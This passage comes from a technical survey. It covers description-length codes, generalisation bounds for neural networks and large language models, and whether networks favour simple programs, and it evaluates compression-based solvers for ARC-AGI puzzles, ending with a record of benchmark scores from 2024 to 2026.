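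The regret is convenient because it needs no separate test set, but each block serves as test data before the network trains on it. Because the blocks grow, networks trained on at least half of the data predict nearly half of the labels. The regret is therefore close to an average of test losses at different dataset sizes, minus the final training loss. The gap in loss is also a test loss minus the final training loss, so a strong correlation between the two is not very surprising and is weaker evidence for the role of compression than it first appears.

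Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem that links the regret to the length of the weights. Imagine keeping the images fixed, drawing new labels for them from the true source, and training again, many times over. Each run ends with some setting of the weights. A code based on how often each setting occurs gives short strings to the common ones. For a training procedure with no randomness of its own, the theorem states that

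average regret ≥ average length of the weights in this code.

The theorem requires the trained network to give its training labels at least as high a probability as would someone who tried to infer them from only the images and the final weights. This condition fails when a network underfits, because it then gives its labels a low probability. It can also fail when a network memorises so strongly that the weights nearly identify the labels. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had training accuracies below 25 per cent and negative regrets, which cannot be description lengths.

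Nobody can check the condition directly, because it involves every training run that might have happened. It matters less for networks that fit their data almost perfectly, because their regret nearly equals the whole prequential length. That length is an upper limit on the length of the weights even when the condition fails, since no probability exceeds 1.

A bigger weakness is that Alice and Bob could use this code only if they knew the true probabilities of the labels. If every image has one correct label, drawing the labels again gives the same labels and therefore the same weights. The weights then take zero bits in this code, so we learn little from the theorem about how many bits a network needs in a usable code.

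Yang and colleagues derive a limit on test errors from the PAC-MDL theorem, but it is always too loose to be useful. Their message has to state which examples were in the training set. With 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, this takes about 19,993 bits, and each bit raises the limit by about one error. The limit allows all 10,000 test answers to be wrong, whatever the regret, and the exact calculation gives the same result. The evidence for regret as a measure of complexity therefore comes from the correlations.

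### Guarantees for networks that people use

Other researchers have compressed real networks and used the compressed lengths in Occam-type bounds. A bound is useful, or "non-vacuous", only if it guarantees better performance than guessing. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained one in 2017 for a small MNIST network with noise in its weights. Zhou and colleagues later used existing compression methods to obtain one for MobileNet, which was trained on more than 1.2 million photographs.

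Language models are harder because the words in a document are not independent examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as the examples and covered models with up to 849 million parameters. But because there are far fewer documents than words, the models had to be compressed so severely that those with the best guarantees produced ungrammatical text.

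Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token. For each token, they compare the model's loss with the loss it should expect given the preceding text. These differences average out over a long text even though the tokens depend on one another. If the loss can vary by up to Δ bits per token, then with probability at least 1 − δ

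expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where L is the length of the model in bits and m is the number of tokens. They applied this to Meta's Llama 2 models, with each weight rounded to 2 bits, and a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Loss at most, bits per token | Wrong about the next token at most |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.50% |
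| Llama 2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The smallest model takes about 14 billion bits at this precision, which makes the square root 0.064. If Δ is 20 bits, the penalty for length is 1.3 bits per token for the smallest model and 4.0 for the largest. The largest model fits the text best but has the weakest guarantee, because the length is still proportional to the number of weights when every weight is rounded to 2 bits.

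The guarantee covers more than simple word statistics. On another text collection, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a limit of 7.6 bits per token for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The best limit for a table of how often each token follows another was 10.5 bits per token. Tables based on longer sequences had worse limits because they had too many entries to store.

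The guarantee also concerns only new continuations of passages in the text collection, so it does not directly cover new passages. It applies to the rounded models, whereas people may want a guarantee for the original models, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* points out.

Lotfi and colleagues also used rounding to separate patterns from memorised facts. They trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short formulas and on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the patterned ones. This fits the idea that rules take up less room in the weights than facts that follow no rule.

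### Longer networks with shorter descriptions

When developers train a bigger language model, they usually increase the amount of text as well. The cheapest way to reach a given loss uses roughly 20 tokens for each parameter, a proportion that researchers call compute-optimal. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a sharper bound for this case. With D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the main part of the penalty is

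C ln V + √(2C), where C = L ln 2 / D.

At 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter, C is 0.139. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the penalty is then about 2.0 nats per token, compared with a loss of 10.8 nats for uniform guessing. At 1 bit per weight, the penalty would be about 0.6 nats.

Finzi and colleagues then used the prequential regret to estimate how much information a model's weights contain. The loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so each new token adds less to the regret than the one before. For the Pythia models, a family with published training checkpoints, the estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Making the model and its training text 100 times larger would therefore increase the estimated information only about tenfold.

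But the estimate was large, at about 19 bits per parameter for a model with a billion parameters, far more than the 4 bits to which the researchers had rounded the weights. If the trend continues, the two lengths become equal at about 20 billion parameters. The estimate is also not a length in any code because, as Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding*, subtracting the final loss from the prequential total gives Alice no way to send the model in that number of bits.

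Their own method does give a valid code. The prequential code spends most of its bits on the exact text, but Bob needs only a text that would teach the model the same things. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained model, the student, and the same stream of random numbers. At each step:

1. The student generates many candidate batches of training text, which Bob can reproduce from the random numbers.
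2. Alice has a second model, the teacher, which trains on real text. She uses it to pick one of the candidates, in such a way that her picks are distributed like the teacher's own output.
3. She sends Bob the number of the chosen candidate, and both of them train the student on it.

Bob ends up with the trained student and never needs the teacher. The number Alice sends takes few bits when the student and the teacher nearly agree. Suppose the text is a series of coin flips, and the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.7 while the student gives it 0.5. Alice then needs about 0.12 bits per flip, and almost none once the student also reaches 0.7. A prequential code would keep using 0.88 bits per flip indefinitely, because it has to record each outcome.

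Alice also saves bits by keeping the teacher's probability only slightly ahead of the student's. If the teacher moves from 0.5 to 0.7 in ten equal steps and the student catches up after each, sending one flip per step takes about 0.012 bits in total.

For networks with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images, the new code needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. Compute-optimal language models needed about 1 bit per parameter to describe, and larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. Qiu and colleagues used these lengths in the bound of Finzi and colleagues and obtained better guarantees than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not worsen the models' performance. Larger models also had tighter guarantees.

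They also compared networks of different sizes that had reached the same loss. Larger networks took fewer bits to describe, even when the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Groups of up to eight networks that averaged their predictions also took fewer bits than a single network. A larger network learns more from each token, so Alice has to send less before the network reaches a given loss. For networks like these, the premise that a large network needs a long description is wrong.

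The saving partly reflects extra computation, since a bigger student does more computation for each bit it receives and description length does not count running time. Qiu and colleagues also note that the code applies to the student, which only approximates a network trained in the ordinary way. They add that the code keeps counting information the student has since forgotten, so the true length could be lower. Sending a model this way in practice would also require a longer code, because the number of candidates to search roughly doubles with each bit by which teacher and student differ. They calculated the length without doing this search.

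The code can also measure how much a model learns from different kinds of data. Qiu and colleagues found that, given 5 billion tokens of each, a model learned very little from random or endlessly repeating strings, a lot from images, and the most from text. The prequential code cannot make this distinction, because random strings take many bits to send even though there is nothing to learn from them.

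Even at 1 bit per parameter, a trained network's description is long compared with the programs Chollet has in mind. A billion-parameter model would take a billion bits (125 megabytes), while a rule such as addition takes a few hundred. But text has no such short rule, so the fair comparison would be with a symbolic model that predicts text equally well, and nobody has built one.

### Language models as compressors

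Whether a language model counts as a short description depends on how much text it has to explain. Finzi and colleagues give 2 nats per token as a typical loss, which is about 2.9 bits. One gigabyte of Wikipedia contains roughly 250 million tokens, so a model with that loss would compress it to about 90 megabytes.

This leaves out the model. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters takes 1,750 megabytes at 2 bits per weight, which is more than the text itself. The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter launched in 2006 for compressing a fixed extract of Wikipedia, therefore counts the decompression program as part of the length. Without that rule, a contestant could put the whole extract in the program and submit an empty file.

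For the 1.2 trillion tokens that Lotfi and colleagues used, the same weights add only about 0.012 bits per token. The weights therefore add very little to the length of a message that encodes a large part of the internet, although they add far too much to one that encodes a single gigabyte. Alice could also avoid sending any weights by starting with an untrained model and using a prequential code, but with only one gigabyte of text, the model would still be learning basic English for much of the message.

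Chollet's examples are at the other extreme. A puzzle with two or three examples allows a saving of only a few hundred or a few thousand bits, which is less than it takes to describe the weights of any large network. A program's description looks much shorter, but only because it leaves out the Python interpreter that runs it. A trained language model could be part of the shared language in the same way, if Alice and Bob both had it before the puzzle arrived. The description of a new solution would then contain only the bits the model needed beyond its weights.

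### Do networks favour simple functions?

If trained networks have short descriptions, something must steer training towards them. One explanation is that simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights. According to the 2025 work on an inbuilt Occam's razor, networks with randomly chosen weights compute compressible functions much more often than incompressible ones.

For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, x and y, that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 whenever w₁x + w₂y + b is positive, and 0 otherwise. Of the 16 possible functions from these inputs to 0 or 1, two are constant. If w₁, w₂ and b are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the unit computes one of the two constant functions 55 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if each of the 16 functions were equally likely.

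The example also shows that "simple" depends on the design of the network. No choice of weights makes the unit output 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match, though this function takes only four characters in Python, `x!=y`. Deeper networks can compute it, but some short programs may be hard for them to learn too.

The bias of random networks would explain generalisation if training ended at a roughly random point among the weights that fit the data. But gradient descent does not sample these points at random, and its path depends on where it starts and on the training settings. Weight decay may also bias training towards simplicity, since Musat's theorem links the smallest sufficient weights to the shortest program.

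Shaw and colleagues worked out what an ideal code for Transformers would look like. They call a two-part code universal if, for every dataset, its shortest message is at most a constant longer than the shortest message in any other two-part code. No code for networks of limited size can be universal, because such networks cannot run every program. But they proved that codes for Transformers can approach universality as the Transformers get larger.

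The proof uses a Transformer with most of its weights set so that it acts as an interpreter for a Turing machine. The program is stored in learned tokens placed before the input. Since the interpreter is the same every time, the code assigns the whole network a description length equal to the length of the program. A larger Transformer can run programs that take more steps or use more memory.

Chollet assumes that rules have long descriptions as parametric models, and this proof shows that the assumption is false in principle. With a suitable code, the description of a Transformer that follows a short rule is longer than the rule by at most a constant. This guarantee is of little practical use, though, because the constant may be large and a Transformer is an inefficient way to imitate a Turing machine. Shaw and colleagues add that the guarantee applies to the shortest message, which still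 has to be found.

Ordinary training did not find the hand-set network for parity, even with a smooth version of description length as the objective. The Python program `sum(x)%2` takes 64 bits. The hand-set network is about 14 times as long, and the trained network is more than 40,000 times as long.

### Is deep learning already a search for programs?

Unlike Chollet, many researchers who study the insides of networks think deep learning succeeds because it is already a practical form of program synthesis. On this view, gradient descent finds compact procedures built from simple parts by adjusting continuous numbers, without ever listing programs.

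They point to networks whose workings people have traced. The network that groks modular addition learns to add angles on a circle. In 2020 Olah and colleagues followed the connections inside InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found that a unit responding to cars draws on units for wheels, windows and car bodies. These in turn draw on detectors for edges and curves, which the network reuses for many other objects. This kind of reuse makes a program shorter than a table.

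Any method in a broad class needs roughly (1/ε)^(d/r) parameters to approximate every smooth function of d inputs to within an error of ε, where r measures how smooth the functions are. For a CIFAR-10 photograph d is 3,072, so with r = 1 and an error of 0.1 this is 10^3,072 parameters. Networks with millions of parameters classify such photographs well, so the task must have some special structure. A likely explanation is that the answer can be computed in many small steps, because a neural network of moderate size can imitate any small circuit of logic gates.

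Supporters also point out that larger language models predict new text better, although older statistical advice was that extra parameters lead to overfitting. If training favours simple programs, a larger network gives it more room to find one. The results of Qiu and colleagues fit this explanation well, since the larger networks reached the same loss in fewer bits.

Supporters accept that the theory has gaps. Programs are discrete and weights are continuous, so there is no obvious point at which one program turns into another as the weights change. It is also unclear how gradient descent, which uses only local information, could perform a search that takes exponential time when done by listing programs.

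Supporters often cite the network that can memorise random labels but generalises from real ones, because a preference for simple programs would produce this behaviour. A method that gives each new image the label of the most similar image in its memory would also produce it. This method reproduces any set of training labels, and it does well on new images when similar images tend to have the same label. It is much closer to the database that Chollet describes than to a program.

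A few clear examples don't show that networks usually learn algorithms. Most of the networks that researchers fully understand are small and solve tasks with known answers. Studies of how large language models add have found both rules of thumb and periodic features, along with errors that an exact carrying procedure would not make. Supporters of the algorithmic view reply that the programs may exist in a form that current tools can't detect. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to refute.

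The two sides also mean different things by "program". Supporters include any computation built from small parts, even if the parts are continuous and approximate. Chollet means exact discrete steps that work on inputs unlike those in the training data, though he accepts that a curve can embed a program. The failure on parity and the formal-language networks' miscounting on long strings support his side, because exact solutions existed and training did not find them. Modular addition supports the other side, although the test used new pairs from the same finite table.

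The compression results measure how many bits a network needs to predict data from the same source. They don't show whether the network contains the exact rule, because a network can be a short description of its training source without containing it. Settling that would require measuring both code length and accuracy on much longer inputs for networks trained on tasks with known rules, as Shaw and colleagues did for parity.

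## Puzzle solvers that search for short descriptions

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenters chose one rule and supplied as many examples as the learner needed. Each ARC-AGI puzzle instead has its own rule and only a few examples, because Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a solver acquires a new skill. Some researchers have built solvers that look for the shortest description of each puzzle, which is a fairly direct test of whether minimising description length helps a learner find rules from very little data.

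### Coloured grids and hidden rules

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first set in the series, consists of pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to shrink the big object and give it the colour of the dots around it. A grid has up to 30 by 30 cells with ten possible colours, and a puzzle has 3.3 example pairs on average and usually one test grid (Ferré, 2025, *MADIL*). A guess counts only if the size of the grid and the colour of every cell are right. Solvers get two guesses, though contests before 2024 allowed three.

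There are 400 training puzzles for developers to study, 400 harder ones for public evaluation, and 200 secret ones. Half of the secret puzzles form the private set, which the contests used up to 2024.

The puzzles require no knowledge beyond a few basic ideas. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) traces these to core knowledge, a theory in cognitive science that people build their thinking on a few systems that emerge early in life and deal with objects, actions, numbers and space. The average person can solve 76.2 per cent of the training puzzles and an expert 98.5 per cent, according to 2024 figures cited by Liao and Gu (2025) in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*.

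ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format. Case and Danger explain that its designers removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve, set the difficulty by testing people, and usually combined two or more rules in a puzzle. People spend a median of 2.3 minutes on an attempt.

The examples in a puzzle contain few bits. Ferré's plain code for a grid uses log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for each cell, plus a few bits for the height and width. A grid of 10 by 10 cells takes about 347 bits, so the examples of a typical puzzle with grids of this size take about 2,300. A rule can save bits only if Alice has a language in which the rules of such puzzles are very short.

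### What a search costs, and how a guide makes it cheaper

Most early solvers used a language of grid operations, such as "crop", "mirror" and "recolour", and tried chains of them until one reproduced all the examples. If the language has 100 operations and the right program has ten steps, there are 100^10, or 10^20, ten-step programs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 3,200 years. According to Ferré, searches of this kind often stop at three or four steps.

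Suppose that a guide, such as a neural network trained on other puzzles, proposes each next step and gives the right step a probability of ½ each time. The chance of getting all ten steps right is 1 in 1,024, so a search that samples programs from the guide needs about 1,000 tries.

The guide amounts to a code for programs. It cuts each step from log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to 1 bit, so the right 10-step program takes 10 bits instead of 66. If the right program takes L bits in the guide's code, the search needs 2^L tries on average, so making the program shorter in that code also makes it easier to find.

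A guide can also mislead the search. If it gives nine of the steps a probability of ½ but the tenth a probability of one in a million, the search needs about 500 million tries. This is a danger with ARC-AGI, where each puzzle's rule is supposed to be new to the solver.

The guide also needs solved puzzles to learn from, and these are scarce at the start. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, addresses this by alternating between two phases. In the first, a neural network guides a search for programs that solve a collection of tasks. In the second, the system adds pieces that the solutions have in common to its library of operations. It also trains the guide for the next round, partly on made-up tasks that it creates by running random programs built from the library.

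DreamCoder uses compression to determine what to add to its library. Suppose the library has 100 operations and several solutions contain the same three steps, which take 19.9 bits each time. A single operation that replaced them would take 6.7 bits, saving about 13 bits per use. Defining it would take 19.9 bits once. Having a 101st operation would also lengthen every step of every solution by 0.014 bits, or 14 bits over 100 solutions of ten steps each. Adding the operation would therefore shorten the library and solutions combined if the solutions used it at least three times.

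Even modest savings like these make the search much shorter. A ten-step solution that uses the new operation twice becomes a six-step one, and there are only about 10^12 programs of that length. But adding 100 unnecessary operations would make the search for a ten-step program about 1,000 times longer, so the library has to be selective. If the starting language is too limited for the search to solve anything, DreamCoder has no solutions to compress and its library never grows.

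Ferré reports that solvers that searched a hand-designed grid language, including some with neural guides, mostly scored under 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation and private sets. The exception was Icecuber, a brute-force search that won the first contest in 2020 with 20.6 per cent.

### MADIL: describing the grids before relating them

Ferré thinks searching through chains of operations fails partly because the search is nearly blind. In one training puzzle, coloured lines divide each input grid into four parts, and the top-left part contains a shape. A four-step program solves the puzzle by cropping the top-left part, recolouring the shape with the most common colour in the input, mirroring the result to the right and then mirroring it downwards. Until the last step, the grid has the wrong size, so it is hard to tell whether the search is getting closer to the answer.

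Ferré's solver, MADIL, describes each grid as a combination of parts, using patterns that work in both directions. One pattern, for example, splits a grid into a background colour and everything else, and can also put the two back together. For the puzzle above, MADIL describes the input as a background, a colour for the dividing lines and four subgrids, the first of which has a single colour and a shape. It describes the output as the same background with a symmetrical figure, made from the shape in the first subgrid and the colour of the lines.

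MADIL scores a description with a two-part code. If the output is made entirely of parts that appear in the input, the sender doesn't have to send any bits for it. For example, a 10-by-10 output might have one colour on a plain background and the same shape, apart from mirroring, in all four quarters. Listing every cell takes 347 bits. Stating the two colours and the shape in one quarter, at 1 bit per cell, takes about 32 bits, not counting the size of the grid. If the colours and the shape come from the input, those 32 bits aren't needed.

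The search begins with a model that lists every grid in full. At each step it scores up to 100 ways of refining the model and keeps the one that shortens the total description most. It stops when the model reproduces all the example outputs or when no refinement makes the description shorter. A later version also goes back to try alternatives to early steps, in case the refinement that shortened the description most did not lead to a solution.

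MADIL scores every refinement, so it can build large models without following many branches. The models that solved evaluation puzzles had between 3 and 46 symbols, and 15 on average. Building a 15-symbol model one refinement at a time means scoring at most about 1,500 candidates, while a brute-force search would have to try every combination. Brute force usually reaches only about four symbols, and only four of the correct solutions were that small. MADIL typically takes less than a minute per puzzle on one processor.

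Ferré's program solved 32.1 per cent of the training puzzles, 15.1 per cent of the evaluation puzzles and 7.0 per cent of the private set. He studied only the training puzzles when designing it, which may explain part of the drop from training to evaluation, though the evaluation puzzles are also harder.

MADIL found a model that reproduced all the examples for 69 of the 400 evaluation puzzles, and 57 of these models also got the test right. A short description that fitted the examples was therefore usually the right rule. The bigger problem was that MADIL found none for the other 331 puzzles. Its language may have lacked the necessary pattern, or its search may have followed the wrong branch.

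MADIL minimises the ordinary two-part total with one change: Ferré counts the bits for the data 100 times. A refinement that makes the model 100 bits longer is therefore worth making if it saves more than one bit on the examples. In Zhu and Srebro's notation λ is 1/100, whereas they recommend values well above 1 because they were concerned with noise, which ARC-AGI puzzles don't have. Ferré adds the weight because the few examples stand for a very large number of grids to which the same rule applies. Without it, the search may stop before it has found the parts it needs, though too much weight may lead it to adopt needlessly complicated models.

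MADIL also measures the compression of inputs and outputs separately and gives them equal weight, because otherwise it would describe large inputs in detail and neglect small outputs. After the search, it removes details of the input model that the predictions don't need. If every example has a black background, for instance, the shortest model may require black, and this step allows any colour.

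### CompressARC: short descriptions without symbols

Liao and Gu minimise description length without searching for symbolic programs. Their system, CompressARC, is a neural network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, although Liao and Gu used the training puzzles when they designed it.

Imagine that Alice wants to send Bob a program that prints the whole puzzle, with any grid she likes in place of the missing answer. If the examples follow a rule, the shortest program should exploit it, and then a missing grid that obeys the rule takes fewer bits than one that breaks it. Finding that program directly would mean going through a huge number of candidates, so Liao and Gu fix its form:

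1. A random number generator produces noise.
2. The network turns the noise into a probability for each colour in each cell of each grid.
3. The generator picks the colours according to these probabilities.

Alice chooses the seeds, the numbers that start the generator. She picks the first so that the noise contains useful information about the puzzle, and the second so that the known grids come out exactly right. To get an outcome with probability 2^−k, she has to try about 2^k seeds, and telling Bob which one she chose takes about k bits. Qiu and colleagues use a similar method to measure the length of trained models.

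The loss that CompressARC minimises is the expected length of the two seeds,

KL divergence + cross-entropy.

The KL divergence gives the length of the first seed. It measures how much the noise Alice wants differs from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number she leaves as ordinary noise takes 0 bits. Fixing a number near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, takes 2.6 bits, and fixing it near 2 with the same standard deviation takes 5.5 bits.

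The length of the second seed is given by the cross-entropy, −log₂ of the probability that the network assigns to the known grids. For a puzzle of ordinary size with 760 known cells, this length would be about 2,500 bits if the network gave all ten colours the same probability, and about 11 bits if it gave every correct colour 99 per cent. The missing grid isn't counted in this length, so the network can fill it in freely.

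CompressARC calculates how long the seeds would be without searching for them, since each additional bit would double the search time. Gradient descent then adjusts the noise and the weights to reduce that length. This replaces a search through discrete programs with the standard method for training networks.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. At the end of training, only four of the noise's 18 components still contained information. They held the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to sides, which is roughly the rule a person would write down. But the method does not find this rule reliably. In some repeat runs, one of the four components lost its information early in training, and the network usually failed to solve the puzzle after that.

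CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles (80) and 34.75 per cent of the training puzzles, with about 20 minutes of training for each puzzle. Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, an ordinary image network, on each puzzle using only that puzzle's examples, and it solved 0.75 per cent of the evaluation puzzles (3). CompressARC produced the right answer to many other puzzles but did not rank it among its two guesses. With 1,000 guesses, it would have solved 33.75 per cent of the evaluation puzzles.

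The difference in score between CompressARC and the U-Net cannot all be due to MDL. The U-Net automatically scored zero on every puzzle whose input and output grids differ in shape. It also learned only from the example pairs, while CompressARC used the test input as well. More importantly, the U-Net had none of the layers that Liao and Gu designed for these puzzles. Training CompressARC's own network with and without the KL divergence in its loss would test the principle better.

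The loss also leaves out the network's weights, which make up most of the program. Alice would have to send them too, because they differ for each puzzle, and Liao and Gu concede that it is "somewhat reckless" not to count them. At 32 bits each, the weights come to 2.4 million bits, roughly 1,000 times as many as it takes to list an ordinary puzzle. A better code would probably need far fewer, as with the networks that Blier and Ollivier measured, but nobody has worked out the real total.

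Since the description length doesn't count the weights, the network can store parts of the puzzle in them. In a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape, the component of the noise that described individual cells lost most of its information between steps 600 and 1,000, while the answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu believe the network had memorised this information in its weights. They suggest compressing the weights as well, which under certain conditions would amount to an L2 penalty.

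Like Ferré, they give the data more weight than the model, because they found this worked well. Neither system therefore shows what happens when a solver minimises the unweighted two-part total.

### AlexNot: an evolving population of programs

Case and Danger's AlexNot is an evolutionary solver with no neural network. It uses both MDL and symbols to work on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its search produces a range of answers with approximate probabilities, which is closer to Solomonoff's weighted mixture than to the single shortest program. This suits a contest that allows two guesses.

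AlexNot solves 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set, or 13.33 per cent, and running the whole set costs less than half a cent. Case and Danger compare this with the best entries on the private set in the 2025 contest, where the third-placed entry scored 12.64 per cent, according to ARC Prize. They estimate that AlexNot is more than 5,000 times cheaper.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, developers can study the public puzzles but not the private ones. On ARC-AGI-1, both MADIL and Icecuber did worse on the private set than on the public one, and MADIL's score fell by more than half. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 took more care over difficulty, so the gap may be smaller there. Second, there are only 120 puzzles. If they are a random sample of similar puzzles, a solver that gets 16 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 8 to 21 per cent.

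AlexNot can process all 240 secret puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware, which leaves nearly all the allowed time for another solver. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24.03 per cent, but that was on the private set, which the leaderboard does not use during the contest. Running NVARC alone on the leaderboard puzzles would show how much AlexNot added.

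These scores are well below those of the best recent systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with a language model that writes and tests programs. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry of 2026 scored 91.25 per cent on the private set.

Case and Danger also built AlexNot-ODE, a version for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. It rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business using sparse, noisy measurements. Planetary orbits call for this kind of search. The results also suggest that the method isn't limited to coloured grids, although a solver for equations needs different building blocks from one for puzzles.

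### How much is the principle, and how much the built-in knowledge?

These systems were tested on different sets of puzzles, so their scores can't be used to rank them. The table also includes Icecuber, which does not use MDL, and the small Transformer from Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, which was trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles.

| Solver | Source of its prior knowledge | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | ARC-AGI-1, private | ARC-AGI-2 |
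|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | Hand-written grid operations | 30.8% | 20.6% | – |
| MADIL | Hand-written patterns and functions | 15.1% | 7.0% | – |
| CompressARC | Hand-designed network layers | 20% | – | – |
| Vakde's Transformer | Other puzzles | 44% | – | 7% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written pattern-matchers | – | – | 13.33% (public) |

Vakde's method scored about six times higher on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2, which gives some idea of the difference in difficulty. AlexNot's 13.33 per cent may therefore be a stronger result than CompressARC's 20 per cent, but nobody can convert one score into the other. The number of guesses also varies. Ferré's default is three, although 53 of MADIL's 57 correct solutions were right on the first guess.

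MADIL, CompressARC and AlexNot all depend on knowledge that their designers built in. Ferré's language includes patterns for symmetry, for objects on a background and for grids divided by lines. It also has a function that few people would include in a general-purpose language, which replaces each cell of a given colour with a copy of the whole grid. Case and Danger describe the choice of language and perceptual routines as two further preferences for simplicity, alongside compression.

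CompressARC has no such language, but its network contains layers that do similar work. Some move information one cell in a given direction, and others carry a signal across the grid. The network also treats all colours, rotations and reflections alike, so a solution has to use bits to give any colour or direction a special role. Liao and Gu found that the system can fill gaps, crop grids and join dots with lines, but can't count, rotate or copy shapes, or repeat an operation many times. They believe that each ability comes from particular layers they designed for it. The layers therefore largely determine which puzzles the system can solve, and the loss determines how it combines them for each puzzle.

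MDL allows built-in knowledge as long as Alice and Bob share it beforehand, and with so little data they could hardly do without it. If the code to find the dividing lines in a grid and split it into parts takes 500 characters of Python, or 4,000 bits, it is longer than the 2,300 bits of a typical puzzle. A solver that minimised description length in plain Python would therefore list the grids and never find the rule.

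A shared language is easier to justify when its length is spread over many puzzles. A 100,000-bit library of grid operations is far too long for one puzzle, but over the 800 public puzzles it comes to 125 bits each, and a good library could easily save more than that. Liao and Gu use this argument to defend their network's elaborate design, since a program that prints every puzzle needs to describe the design only once. DreamCoder automates this trade-off, whereas the designers of the other systems made it by judgement, without counting bits.

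An experiment could separate the effect of the description-length criterion from the effects of the language and the search by changing only the criterion, for example by accepting the first program that fits instead of the shortest. In a rough comparison of published results, Icecuber solved 117 evaluation puzzles and MADIL 59, so better building blocks and more searching can outweigh the benefit of a description-length score. But MADIL tested far fewer candidates and solved 16 puzzles that Icecuber did not. Compression seems to have helped MADIL most by guiding the search, because description length can be used to score unfinished models, while a test of the final output cannot.

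Prior knowledge can also come from data. Vakde gave the Transformer little built-in knowledge of grids and trained it on the puzzles of both the training and evaluation sets, with the test answers hidden. The whole run took an hour and a half on a single graphics card and cost 67 cents. Vakde had argued from MDL in *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* that solvers leave three sources of data uncompressed and would improve by compressing each one.

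This Transformer scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, more than twice CompressARC's result, perhaps mainly because it trained on extra puzzles. Other results in Liao and Gu's comparison fit this explanation. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 31 per cent on the same set when it trained only on the test puzzles and 40.3 per cent when it trained on the training puzzles too. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set, so a network can learn from the training puzzles what Ferré, like Liao and Gu, put in by hand. Vakde's Transformer solved only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which usually combine several rules.

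## The public record on ARC-AGI

Chollet wanted ARC-AGI to expose systems that only fit curves to their training data, and for about five years language models did badly on it. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models in 2024, solved about 5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. By December 2026, systems built on large language models could solve more than 90 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and, under one set of test conditions, scored 100 per cent on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

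### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The first big jump came in December 2024 from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent at a setting that used about 170 times as much computation. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, put the cost of this higher setting at $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent for about $12 a puzzle, though Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the saving to fewer attempts in parallel.

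ARC-AGI-2 brought scores down again.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop by Poetiq | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% | – |

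The 2025 figures come from ARC Prize, and Faisal reports that three other teams also passed 85 per cent in the 2026 contest. Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, and the organisers score them on private puzzles. They test commercial models on a separate, semi-private set, which is unpublished but passes through the companies' servers. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average person who took the ARC-AGI-2 test scored 60 per cent.

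Vahdati and colleagues also compared 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whether an approach searched for programs, trained networks or combined the two. Searching for programs did not prevent the drop on puzzles that combine several rules.

### Refinement loops

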